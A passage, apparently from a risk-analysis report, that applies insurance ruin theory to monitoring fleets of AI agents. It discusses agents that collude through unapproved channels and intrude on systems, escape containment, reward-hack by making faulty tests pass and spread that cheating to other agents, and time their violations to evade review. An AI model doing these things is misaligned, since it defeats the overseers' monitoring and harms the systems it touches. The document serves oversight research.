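The risk figures so far assume that attempts are independent and that the company knows its catch rate. Neither assumption is safe when thousands of agents share a model, a monitor and a set of records. Insurers had the same problem with natural disasters. Albrecher writes in *Dependent Risks and Ruin Probabilities in Insurance* that estimates of ruin traditionally treated disasters as independent, mostly because explicit formulas were rarely available without that assumption.

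Failures of AI agents may not be independent if the company is wrong about a catch rate that every attempt shares, if one failure causes another or both have the same cause, or if an agent chooses when and where to act.

### A catch rate that nobody knows for certain

Suppose the fictional company expects 100 attempts in a year, and 1% of missed attempts would be catastrophic. The company is 95% confident that monitoring catches 99% of attempts. It sees a 5% chance that monitoring catches only 50%, perhaps because its tests left out a common kind of attempt.

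| Catch rate | Belief | Expected misses | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 5% | 50 | 39% | 2.0% |
| Total | | | | 2.9% |

Two thirds of the risk comes from a possibility the company considers unlikely. If the company improved the 99% figure to 99.9% and left the doubt at 5%, the total would fall to 2.1%. Halving the doubt to 2.5% instead would lower the total to just under 2%.

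The attempts are independent given the true catch rate, but they are dependent for a company that doesn't know it, because each miss is evidence that the monitor is poor. If the first attempt gets through, the company should raise the probability it assigns to a 50% catch rate from 5% to 72%. Its estimate of the chance that the next attempt gets through then rises from 3.5% to 37%.

The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 2.9% when averaged over the two possible catch rates. Using the average catch rate of 96.55% instead gives 3.45 expected misses and a 3.4% chance, which is too high. The expected number of catastrophes is the same either way, but with two possible rates, more of them fall in the same bad years, and a second catastrophe in a year doesn't raise the chance of having at least one. If x is the expected number of catastrophes in a year, the chance of at least one is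 1 − e^(−x). This function flattens as x grows, so its average over several values of x is below its value at the average x.

Dependence has the opposite effect when ruin requires an accumulation of misses: it makes ruin more likely. Suppose the reserve can absorb ten equal misses and the company can't repair anything within the year, so 11 misses mean ruin. If misses are independent and 3.45 are expected, the chance of 11 or more is 0.09%. With the two possible catch rates, 50% and 99%, the chance is 5%, about 55 times higher, because the company will almost certainly have more than ten misses if the rate is 50% and almost certainly won't if it is 99%.

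Using the average catch rate therefore slightly overstates the risk of a single large failure and badly understates the risk of accumulation.

### Why a larger reserve stops helping

Lundberg's bound falls exponentially as the reserve grows, but it assumes a known load. Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel (2011), in *Explicit ruin formulas for models with dependence among risks*, show what happens when the losses all depend on one unknown parameter. Their method is to calculate the ruin probability separately for each possible value of that parameter, then average the results, weighted by how likely each value is. If the catch rate is the unknown,

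ψ(u) = Σ P(c) × ψ(u given c), summed over the possible values of c

Where c is so low that the load is 1 or more, ψ(u given c) is 1 for any reserve. The other terms shrink to zero as the reserve grows. What remains is

ψ(u) → P(ρ ≥ 1)

so no reserve can lower the ruin probability below the chance that the load is at least 1.

The baseline company from earlier, with 10 attempts a month and a reserve of 10 average losses, had a ruin probability of 0.34% at a catch rate of 95%. If there is a 5% chance that the catch rate is really 50%, the ruin probability rises to 5.3%. Doubling the reserve lowers this to 5.002%, and even an enormous reserve leaves it at 5%.

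The larger reserve does delay ruin. At a catch rate of 50%, the company loses about four units a month more than it repairs, so a reserve of 10 lasts roughly three months and a reserve of 20 about five. The formula assumes that the company never changes its monitor, but a real company might do so after noticing the losses. Insurers similarly adjust premiums as claims reveal the true risk. Albrecher and colleagues trace the averaging method to Bühlmann (1972), who used it to study such premiums.

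Suppose instead that the company thinks any catch rate between 88% and 98% is equally likely. The load is 1 or more when the catch rate is below 90%, which has a 20% probability, so the limit is 20%.

| Reserve | Ruin probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 21% |
| Unlimited | 20% |

A tenfold larger reserve cuts the part of the ruin probability above 20% only about ninefold, whereas at a known catch rate of 95% it would practically eliminate the risk. The decline is slow because some of the possible loads are just below 1, where extra reserve helps very little. Albrecher and colleagues find the same slow decline, in proportion to 1/u, in examples where the belief follows a gamma distribution.

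Their results also suggest a remedy, which is to establish a minimum catch rate that keeps the load under 1. The ruin probability is then at most its value at that minimum, and it again falls exponentially as the reserve grows. With a guaranteed minimum of 92%, the baseline company's ruin probability would be at most 11%, and a reserve of 22 would bring it below 1%. A company choosing a reserve should therefore base its decision more on the lowest catch rate it can't rule out than on its best estimate.

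The attempt rate can be uncertain in the same way. If the catch rate is known to be 95%, the baseline company's load reaches 1 at 20 attempts a month, so the limit is the chance that the true attempt rate is at least 20 a month.

Errors in different estimates can also be connected. Suppose, as before, there is a 5% chance that the fictional company's estimate of its catch rate is wrong, and also a 5% chance that q is 5% instead of 1%. If the two errors are unrelated, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 3.2%. If they always occur together, for instance because one kind of attempt is both hard to detect and unusually damaging, it is 5.5%.

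A single shared unknown can represent the dependence in almost any long series of losses whose order carries no information. This follows from a theorem of de Finetti that Bühlmann later generalised. A shared unknown can't represent a monitor that gets worse over time, or a miss that causes other misses.

### Causes that strike many agents at once

Suppose that once every 50 years, on average, a faulty model update causes 200 of the fictional company's agents to do $50,000 of damage each before anyone can stop them. The total is $10 million, twice the reserve. Averaged over time, this adds four misses a year. If those misses were independent, they would raise the yearly chance of a single ruinous failure from 1% to 1.4%. Because they happen together, the yearly chance of ruin is about 3%.

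Nagaraj and Lee prove a general result about such common shocks. In their model, each agent's harm is the sum of an independent part, which averages 0.15 units, and a shock of 1 unit that hits every agent in 3% of periods. They look at the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of periods. With many agents, the independent parts average out, so harm per agent is 1.15 in the 3% of periods with a shock and 0.15 otherwise. The worst 5% of periods therefore average

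(3 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.15) / 5 = 0.75

compared with an expected harm of 0.18. In a simulation with 2,048 agents, the figure was 0.752. Without the shock it would have fallen towards 0.15 as the number of agents grew.

Adding agents that run on the same model doesn't reduce the risk from a fault they all share. For a company with a fixed reserve, it makes ruin more likely, because the total harm is the harm per agent multiplied by the number of agents. Releasing an update to a few agents first would limit the harm, since fewer agents would be exposed before anyone noticed the fault.

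Nagaraj and Lee then let agents react to one another. If each agent takes on 60% of the average harm of its peers, both the expected harm and the figure for the worst periods become 2.5 times as large. Each agent's response to the shock adds to the other agents' responses, although the shock is unchanged.

They also show that agents can fail together without sharing a model if they rely on one another more under stress. In their example, agents take on 10% of their peers' average harm in normal periods and 60% in the 3% of periods that are stressful. Average harm in the worst 5% of periods is then 0.29, against an expected 0.17, even though the original faults are independent. Using a different model for each agent wouldn't help. Splitting the agents into groups that face separate conditions would help, but the benefit grows slowly.

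Nagaraj and Lee call the rise under stress a conjecture, and the available evidence doesn't settle it. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models followed their own private information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for people. That suggests AI agents don't usually defer to one another much, but the experiment didn't test them under stress.

### A simulation of the Hugging Face incident

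The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not fail independently. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through an unapproved channel, and roughly 700 of them took part in the intrusion. If each agent had independently had a 1% chance of joining, about 12 would have done so.

In *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) simulated how a single agent could cause an incident of this kind. The agent has to take a forbidden shortcut, escape its containment, obtain usable access, keep that access for long enough, and go undetected. The probability of each step depends on randomly drawn inputs, such as the agent's capability and the weakness of each control. They ran the simulation 100,000 times for each of four sets of controls.

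| Controls | Runs that ended in an incident |
|---|---|
| All weak | 2.50% |
| Strong network isolation, others weak | 1.87% |
| Strong monitoring, others weak | 1.09% |
| All strong | 0.30% |

The steps share two inputs. Greater capability makes each of the first four steps more likely, and weak monitoring helps the agent keep its access and avoid detection. With weak controls, the incident rate was zero among the least capable fifth of agents and 6.2% when capability and monitoring weakness were both in their highest fifth.

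On average, though, this dependence has a small effect. Multiplying the average probabilities of the five steps, as if the steps were independent, gives about 2.2% instead of 2.5%.

Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that real dependence could be stronger, for example if one configuration error weakened isolation, credentials and monitoring together. Suppose a company's controls are strong, but there is a 10% chance that such an error has made them all weak. Based on their figures, its risk rises from roughly 0.30% to 0.52%, and nearly half of the 0.52% comes from the possible error.

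The absolute percentages mean little because the inputs are judgements, not measurements. The ranking is more reliable. When the simulation varied every coefficient by up to 25%, strong controls in all areas gave the lowest rate in all 300 trials. But those trials kept the same shared inputs, so they don't test what would happen if the controls tended to fail together. The simulation also leaves out one agent's influence on another, which seems to have mattered a great deal in the real incident.

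### When one failure sets off others

Suppose each miss sets off β further misses on average, each of those sets off β more, and so on. Nagaraj and Lee call β the branching ratio. If it is below 1, one original miss leads to a total of

1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β)

misses on average, and the load rises from ρ to ρ/(1 − β). To keep the load below 1, the company needs β to be less than 1 − ρ. The baseline company has a load of 0.5, so it is certain to be ruined once each miss sets off half a further miss on average. No individual chain of misses would be likely to grow very large at that point, but the company could no longer repair the damage fast enough.

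Clustering makes ruin more likely. The table gives Lundberg's upper bound on the ruin probability for the baseline company, assuming that all the damage from one chain arrives at once. The last column gives the bound for the same average number of misses when they are independent.

| β | Load | Bound with chains | Bound with independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.9% | 1.2% |
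| 0.25 | 0.67 | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 42% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

In this calculation, each miss sets off a Poisson-distributed number of further misses with mean β. If G is the average of e^(R × total chain damage), then G = E[e^(RX)] × e^(β(G − 1)), and G replaces E[e^(RX)] in the equation that defines R.

Above a branching ratio of 1, a single failure can reach a large part of a fleet of any size. In Nagaraj and Lee's random network, the share S that such an outbreak reaches is the positive solution of

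S = 1 − e^(−βS)

which is 31% when β is 1.2 and 80% when β is 2. Splitting the fleet into isolated groups limits the damage from one starting point. At a β of 2, two groups reduce the reach of an outbreak to 40% of the fleet, and 16 groups reduce it to 5%. An attacker who can start an outbreak in every group gets the full 80% again.

A fault can spread between agents through shared credentials or tools, or when one agent persuades another to do something harmful. Nagaraj and Lee give an example in which each compromised agent affects 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through persuasion. Neither route could sustain an outbreak alone, but together they give a β of 1.2. A company that isolated only its networks and credentials would not block the spread through persuasion.

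The routes add up like this only if a persuaded agent can then spread the problem in both ways. If it can only persuade others, an outbreak requires at least one route to exceed 1 by itself.

### How cheating spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured this kind of influence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Under the rules, agents could not write code to fit the test and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

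In most of the experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of them cheated when working alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work. When the experimenters planted one cheat labelled as accepted in that record, the cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%. For GPT-4.1, it rose from 9% to 86%.

The 44% starting rate seems to come mostly from one sentence, which told agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents who were given that sentence and saw no cheating, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence, 4 cheated. A sentence in shared instructions is a common cause, like a faulty update, because every agent reads it.

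Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first of two problems, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

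That gap probably overstates the effect of a neighbour's example. Agents weren't randomly assigned cheating neighbours, and the problem they worked on strongly affected whether they cheated, since none of the 3,055 agents working on the second problem did. Some agents also cheated before any of their neighbours had. Seeing honest teammates fail may have been enough to prompt them, as it raised cheating from 0% to 14% in a separate experiment. The experiments with planted records are better evidence of cause and effect, because Vaid decided what each agent saw.

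#### When a catch doesn't stop the spread

The formulas so far assume that a caught attempt has no further effect. The most troubling result for the ruin model comes from an experiment in which an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 34% of the agents who then saw one cheated too.

Suppose the baseline company catches 95% of attempts, and each attempt that other agents see leads to an average of 0.5 more attempts. If agents see only the missed attempts, the total number of attempts rises by less than 3%. If they also see the caught attempts, the total doubles. The load then goes from 0.5 to 1 and ruin is certain, although the catch rate hasn't changed. A company should therefore consider hiding caught attempts from its agents. Vaid hasn't tested whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop the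 spread.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. In the networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30% without them. Warnings worked less well once the record had labelled a cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered cheating only from 96% to 68%.

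Handing over to a new agent also seems to limit the spread of cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

These figures don't give a branching ratio for real deployments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and cheating on a test causes no harm outside the test. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since Hu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

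### Agents that choose their moment

Random failures are no more likely where review is weak, but an agent pursuing a goal might choose to act there. The theory of inspection games, which began with arms control in the 1960s, studies this problem (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995, *Inspection Games*). An inspector who can't check everything has to decide what to check, knowing that the other side will respond. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The inspector has to allow for the possibility that the other side has tampered with the items available to sample.

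#### Choosing what to attack

Suppose an agent can take two kinds of action, equally common in its normal work. A harmful action of the first kind causes a loss of 1 unit, and one of the second kind causes a loss of 100. The company can review half of all actions, and a review always stops the harm.

If the company reviews half of each kind, an agent that wants to do as much damage as possible will choose the more harmful kind and do 50 units of damage per attempt on average. The company can minimize the worst-case loss by making the expected losses from the two kinds equal. If it reviews a share p of the more harmful kind, it can review a share 1 − p of the less harmful kind. The expected losses are then 100(1 − p) and 1 × p, which are equal when p is 100/101, or about 99%. The agent can then do at most about 0.99 units of damage per attempt on average, so the same amount of review cuts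 the worst-case loss about 50-fold.

The average catch rate is a poor guide to expected loss. The company reviews half of all cases under both policies. Under the better policy, the catch rate is 99% if the agent always attempts the high-loss kind and 1% if it always attempts the low-loss kind. The expected loss is 0.99 in both cases, even though a measured catch rate of 99% would look excellent and one of 1% would look disastrous.

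The share of misses that are catastrophic also depends on how the agent chooses what to attempt. If chance determines the kind of attempt, 1% of attempts are catastrophic, and the company catches 99% of every kind, the risk of catastrophe over 100 attempts is 1%. If the agent makes only catastrophic attempts, every miss is a catastrophe and the risk is 63%. Against such an agent, the company needs to know its catch rate for the worst actions, because a high catch rate for other actions doesn't compensate.

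Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compare chance and strategy directly and find that they call for different defences. Against chance, the best policy is to concentrate resources on priority sites. In the example above, the difference is tiny, because reviewing every costly case and no cheap ones would leave a worst-case loss of 1 instead of 0.99. It is larger when the damages are closer together, such as 60 and 100:

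| Review policy | Average loss if chance picks the kind | Loss if the agent picks the kind |
|---|---|---|
| All of the 100-unit kind, none of the 60-unit kind | 30 | 60 |
| 62.5% of the 100-unit kind, 37.5% of the 60-unit kind | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The mixed policy performs worse against honest mistakes, but agents can't exploit it. Which policy is better depends on how likely the company thinks it is that its agents choose their targets.

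#### Choosing when to act

An agent might also choose when to commit a violation. In the simplest version of Dresher's game, an inspector has one inspection to use over two days, and the violator sees whether the inspector uses it on the first day. The violator gains 1 unit at the inspector's expense if the violation succeeds and loses 1 unit if the inspector catches it.

If the inspector always checks on the first day, the violator simply waits for the second. If the inspector always waits, the violator acts on the first. Tossing a coin is better, but waiting still gains the violator half a unit on average, because half the time the second day is free of inspection. The inspector does best to check on the first day with probability 1/3. The violator then gains 1/3 on average either way:

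- By acting on the first day, it loses 1 with probability 1/3 and gains 1 with probability 2/3.
- By waiting, it gains 1 if the inspector has already used the inspection, which has probability 1/3. Otherwise, it does nothing.

When both sides play optimally, the violator acts on the first day a third of the time. A violation happens in five games out of nine, and the inspector catches one violation in five. A company that reviewed one day in two and expected to catch half of all violations would overestimate its catch rate by a factor of 2.5.

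The catch rate also doesn't count violations that inspections deter. In the other four of the nine games, the violator waits and then does nothing because it knows an inspection is coming.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the game for any number of periods, inspections and intended violations, with a different reward for each violation. With five inspections over ten days and a single intended violation, the inspector should check on the first day with a probability of about 40%, slightly less than an even spread would suggest. The violator still gains about 0.2 units on average. It would gain nothing if it couldn't see the inspections, which is a good argument for hiding how much of a review budget is left.

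The inspector's best strategy depends only on the penalty for being caught and on how many periods and inspections remain, not on how many violations have already succeeded or what the next one is worth. A company can therefore follow the strategy even if it doesn't know about the violations it missed.

Openness can help in a different way. Avenhaus and colleagues show that inspection games allow for *leadership*, in which the inspector announces a random schedule and commits to it. In von Stengel's model, the violator then acts legally while any inspections remain. In the two-day game, violations would fall from five games in nine to one in three. The inspector would catch none of them, because they would occur only after it had used its inspection. A company that judged this policy by its catch rate would probably abandon it.

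Deterrence requires that the violator lose something when caught. The penalty is clear for a country or a tax evader, but it is less clear what would deter an AI agent. Von Stengel's model also assumes that an inspection never misses a violation and that the game ends at the first detected violation. In the ruin model, these assumptions correspond to perfect recall and a company that permanently stops its agents after first catching a violation.

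A damage cap helps here because it doesn't require the company to predict the agent's choice. In the example with damages of 1 and 100, suppose the company reviews half of each kind but caps any loss at 10 units. The worst-case loss per attempt falls from 50 to 5, provided the cap holds and the agent can't get around it by splitting one large action into several small ones.

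## How much evidence the inputs need

A company using these formulas has to estimate the inputs from its own records, where the most important failures are the least likely to appear. Staged tests can measure some inputs with fairly little effort, but waiting for enough evidence on others, such as the catastrophic share, could take centuries.

### The rule of three

Suppose a company has run n independent episodes without a failure. If each episode fails with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when np is 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than

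3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time.

Transluce found no severe monitor evasion in 3,671 of its own coding sessions. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,200, or about 8,000 cases in 10 million sessions. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10 million takes 30 million episodes without a failure, which is three years of work at the fictional company. If one failure occurs, the number needed rises to about 47 million.

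The same rule applies to any input that is a proportion. The table assumes 10 million episodes, 100 attempts and 10 misses a year.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Evidence needed | Time at the fictional company |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 miss in 10 million episodes | 30 million episodes without a miss | 3 years |
| Fewer than 1 catastrophic miss in a billion episodes | 3 billion episodes without one | 300 years |
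| Catch rate above 99% | 300 attempts without a miss | 3 years, or less with staged attempts |
| Catastrophic share below 1% | 300 misses, none catastrophic | 30 years |
| Cap leak rate below 1% | 300 losses that the cap stops | Over 30 years, or less with staged losses |

The fictional company's yearly risk of 1% assumes a rate of one catastrophic miss per billion episodes, and confirming that rate directly would take 300 years. Splitting the rate into a, c and q doesn't help by itself, because showing that q is below 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 misses, which would also take 300 years to collect.

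The company can also gather evidence by staging failures. It can plant harmful commands in a copy of its systems and count how many the monitor stops, or submit oversized payments to see whether the cap holds. It might finish 300 such tests in a week. But the tests have to resemble real attempts and differ from one another, because repeating one test 300 times provides evidence about only one case.

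Real episodes aren't fully independent. If 3,671 sessions without the behaviour came from 50 projects, and the behaviour depended entirely on the project, the sessions would count as only 50 observations. The upper limit on the behaviour's rate would then be about 6% instead of 0.08%.

A clean record is also weak evidence that a longer run of future episodes will be clean. Suppose the company initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean episodes, the chance that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). That is about 1 in 2 if m equals n, and about 1 in 11 if m is ten times n. The company could be more confident if it had good reason, from outside the record, to expect a low failure rate.

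### When the monitor is imperfect

An episode counts as clean if nobody noticed a failure in it. If p is the failure rate per episode and the monitor recognises a share d of failures, the chance that n episodes all look clean is (1 − dp)^n, and the upper limit on p becomes 3/(dn). With a recall (d) of 80%, the upper limit from Transluce's sessions would rise from 8,000 to about 10,000 cases in 10 million. At the same recall, showing a rate below 1 in 10 million would take 37.5 million clean episodes.

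This correction is small, but it requires knowing d. If the AI judge that Transluce used never recognises some kind of evasion, d is zero for that kind, and no number of clean sessions can put an upper limit on estimates of how common it is. Tarre reported that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how often its monitor misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic.

One cautious approach is to put a lower limit for d into the formula. If the company is 95% confident that d is at least 60%, using 60% gives an upper limit of 5/n. Each of the two steps has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined claim holds with at least 90% confidence.

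### The same problem in aircraft software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

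Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which successive fixes lowered a program's failure rate per input from 98% to 0.08%. On that trend, reaching the required reliability would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. As in Bishop and Bloomfield's theory, the faults that cause failures least often remain longest. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running.

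AI companies have an advantage over aircraft makers, because they can run millions of episodes in parallel. But those episodes are evidence mainly about the model that ran them. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers have to rebuild their confidence by running the repaired program for a long time. Replacing an AI model is a much larger change than repairing a program. If the fictional company replaced its model every six months, each model would run 5 million episodes, and even if none of them failed, that would show only that the failure rate was below 1 in 1.7 million.

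Evidence about how engineers designed and built a system can add to the evidence from testing. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining the two would let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not as high as the most critical systems require.

### Auditing unflagged runs

A company can learn about its misses without waiting for damage by reviewing a random sample of the runs that its monitor didn't flag. If it reviews 5% of them and finds 2 misses, the natural estimate is 2/0.05, or 40 misses in total.

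The uncertainty is large because the number of misses in the sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is 7.2, the chance of finding two or fewer is 2.5%. If it is 0.24, the chance of finding two or more is also 2.5%. Dividing both expected numbers by 0.05 gives a 95% range of about 5 to 144 misses.

The fictional company repairs $1 million of damage a year, enough for 20 average misses. Its load would be about 0.25 at 5 misses a year, 2 at 40, and about 7 at 144, so the audit can't show whether the company repairs damage faster than it arrives. If the monitor caught 90 attempts in the same year, the catch rate could be anywhere from 38% to 95%.

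Auditing is also expensive, since 5% of 10 million runs is 500,000. If the company had 10 misses a year, such a sample would have a 61% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 60 misses across all 10 million runs.

The company could focus on the episodes where a miss would do the most harm. Suppose 1% of episodes give the agent access to live systems. The company could review all 100,000 of those and 1% of the rest, about 200,000 reviews in total. It would then have an exact count of misses in the dangerous group, if its reviewers were reliable. The estimate for the other group would be very rough, because each miss in that sample would represent 100.

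Reviewers also overlook some misses. If they recognise only 80% of the misses in a 5% sample, finding 2 suggests 50 in total, rather than the 40 you would estimate if they recognised every one.

### Comparing two monitors

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then checking how many in a second catch have marks. A company can use the same method with two monitors.

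Suppose one monitor catches 80 attempts, another catches 60, and 48 of these are the same. The second monitor caught 48 of the first one's 80, which suggests a recall of 60%. Since it caught 60 attempts in all, there were probably about 60/0.6, or 100. In general,

total attempts ≈ (first monitor's catches × second monitor's catches) / shared catches

The two monitors together caught 92 different attempts, so the estimate implies that both monitors missed another 8. If their errors are independent, the 95% range for the total number of attempts is about 92 to 108, much narrower than the range from the audit.

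That independence is hard to justify, because monitors that use similar models or read the same incomplete logs probably miss some of the same kinds of attempt. Suppose there were another 100 attempts of a kind that neither monitor can recognise. The counts would not change, so the estimate would still be 100 attempts. The true total would be 200, and the number that neither monitor caught would be 108 instead of 8.

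Butler and Finelli raise a similar objection to safety systems that run several separately written programs at once. No feasible experiment can confirm that such programs fail independently at very high levels of reliability, as engineers had assumed.

Conversely, if one monitor specialises in payments and the other in deleted files, they will catch few of the same attempts, and the formula will overestimate the total.

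The method works as long as one of the two monitors is equally likely to catch every attempt. A random audit by a reliable reviewer comes close to this, because every run is equally likely to be reviewed. The company could therefore compare its automated monitors routinely and use occasional random audits to look for attempts that both monitors miss.

### When agents keep their progress

Some harms take several steps. An agent might have to escape its sandbox, get access to a server and then copy itself there. Evaluators can test each step separately by starting the agent from a prepared state. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study what a clean record on such tests shows about an agent that can try many times.

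One reanalysis uses a 2024 evaluation in which two early Gemini models failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. If the four milestones are equally hard, these forty failures limit the success rate on each to at most 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence. The chance of passing all four without a failure would then be at most 0.088^4, or about 1 in 17,000. If the evaluators had instead run all forty tests on the whole task and every one had failed, they could have limited its success rate only to 8.8%.

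Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then ask how many tries the agent can have before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. A try here is one go at one milestone. The answer depends on what happens after a failure:

- If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. The clean record supports up to 169 tries, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof.
- If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total. The same record supports just 10 tries.

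If p is the success rate per milestone and B is the number of tries, the risk is roughly Bp⁴ when failures erase all progress. When failures erase none, it is roughly (Bp)⁴/24, as long as Bp is small. Doubling the number of tries doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second. To limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million tries, evaluators would need about 1,200 clean tests if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none.

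Agents that leave notes for their successors, as some did in the incidents Bouke examined, pass on at least part of their progress. A company that reliably deletes an agent's files and revokes its credentials after each failed run could therefore need far less evidence.

All these figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in deployment than in the tests, whatever has happened before. This assumption can easily fail. Suppose an agent has probability r of being able to do both steps of a task, and otherwise can do neither. Its chance of completing the task is r, but multiplying the two steps' success rates gives r². Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the assumption can't be checked from the tests. They also cite 2024 research that found that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

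### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

As the number of test queries grows, the negative logarithm of the highest failure probability among them tends to shrink as a power of that number. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, introduced earlier, relies on this pattern.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries causes a failure 1 time in 9 million, and the worst of 1,000 does so 1 time in 3,000. The negative natural logarithm of the failure probability has fallen from 16 to 8. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will cause a failure about 2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 14% of the time. Developers can therefore use a small test to estimate the risk of failures that nobody has yet seen.

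When Jones and colleagues forecast the highest risk in their misuse tests, their method underestimated it 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries, underestimated it 72% of the time. But they never forecast risk across more than a thousandfold increase in volume, and going from 1,000 test queries to 10 million episodes is a ten-thousandfold increase. Their method also extrapolates from only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can distort the forecast.

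OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. OpenAI takes real past conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model, and bases its prediction on the rate of misbehaviour in the new replies. The study used about 1.3 million conversations and covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, although the largest errors could be about ten times as large.

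Replaying an agent's work is harder, because running its commands again could do real damage. OpenAI had another AI model imitate the tools and gave it access to the original run and a copy of the code. A model that tried to tell the simulated runs from real ones did no better than chance.

Realistic replays also reduce the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated traffic as a test, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and almost 100% of traditional tests.

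OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. So the method might be able to estimate an attempt rate like the fictional company's 1 in 100,000 episodes, but not a rate of one catastrophic miss in a billion.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes a way to estimate the probability of such rare events without observing any. Researchers would analyse the network's internal structure to find combinations of features that lead to a catastrophe. In a simplified example, a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the rest, the chance is 1 in 10^40, too small to measure by sampling. If the 20 features always occurred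 together, the chance would be 1%, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

The method also needs an automatic detector of catastrophic actions, and the Alignment Research Center says it doesn't know how to build a good enough one. In the center's early experiments, the method did not outperform importance sampling, which tests dangerous inputs more often than they occur and then corrects for this.

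### How large the damage could be

A company that knew its miss rate exactly would still need to know the size of the losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* found no established history of insurance claims for AI agents, so it estimates losses from scenarios. Its software classifies each action in an agent's log and scores it for irreversibility, reach and other factors. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so reading a file, which scores zero for irreversibility, adds no risk. The software then combines the result with the value of the customer's assets.

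In one example, an agent had to fix how a program read dates and then update a live database. It took ten actions, eight of which only read files or ran checks. Nearly all the estimated risk came from updating the database without a trial run. With $29,200 at stake and an estimated 22% chance of failure, the expected loss was about $6,500.

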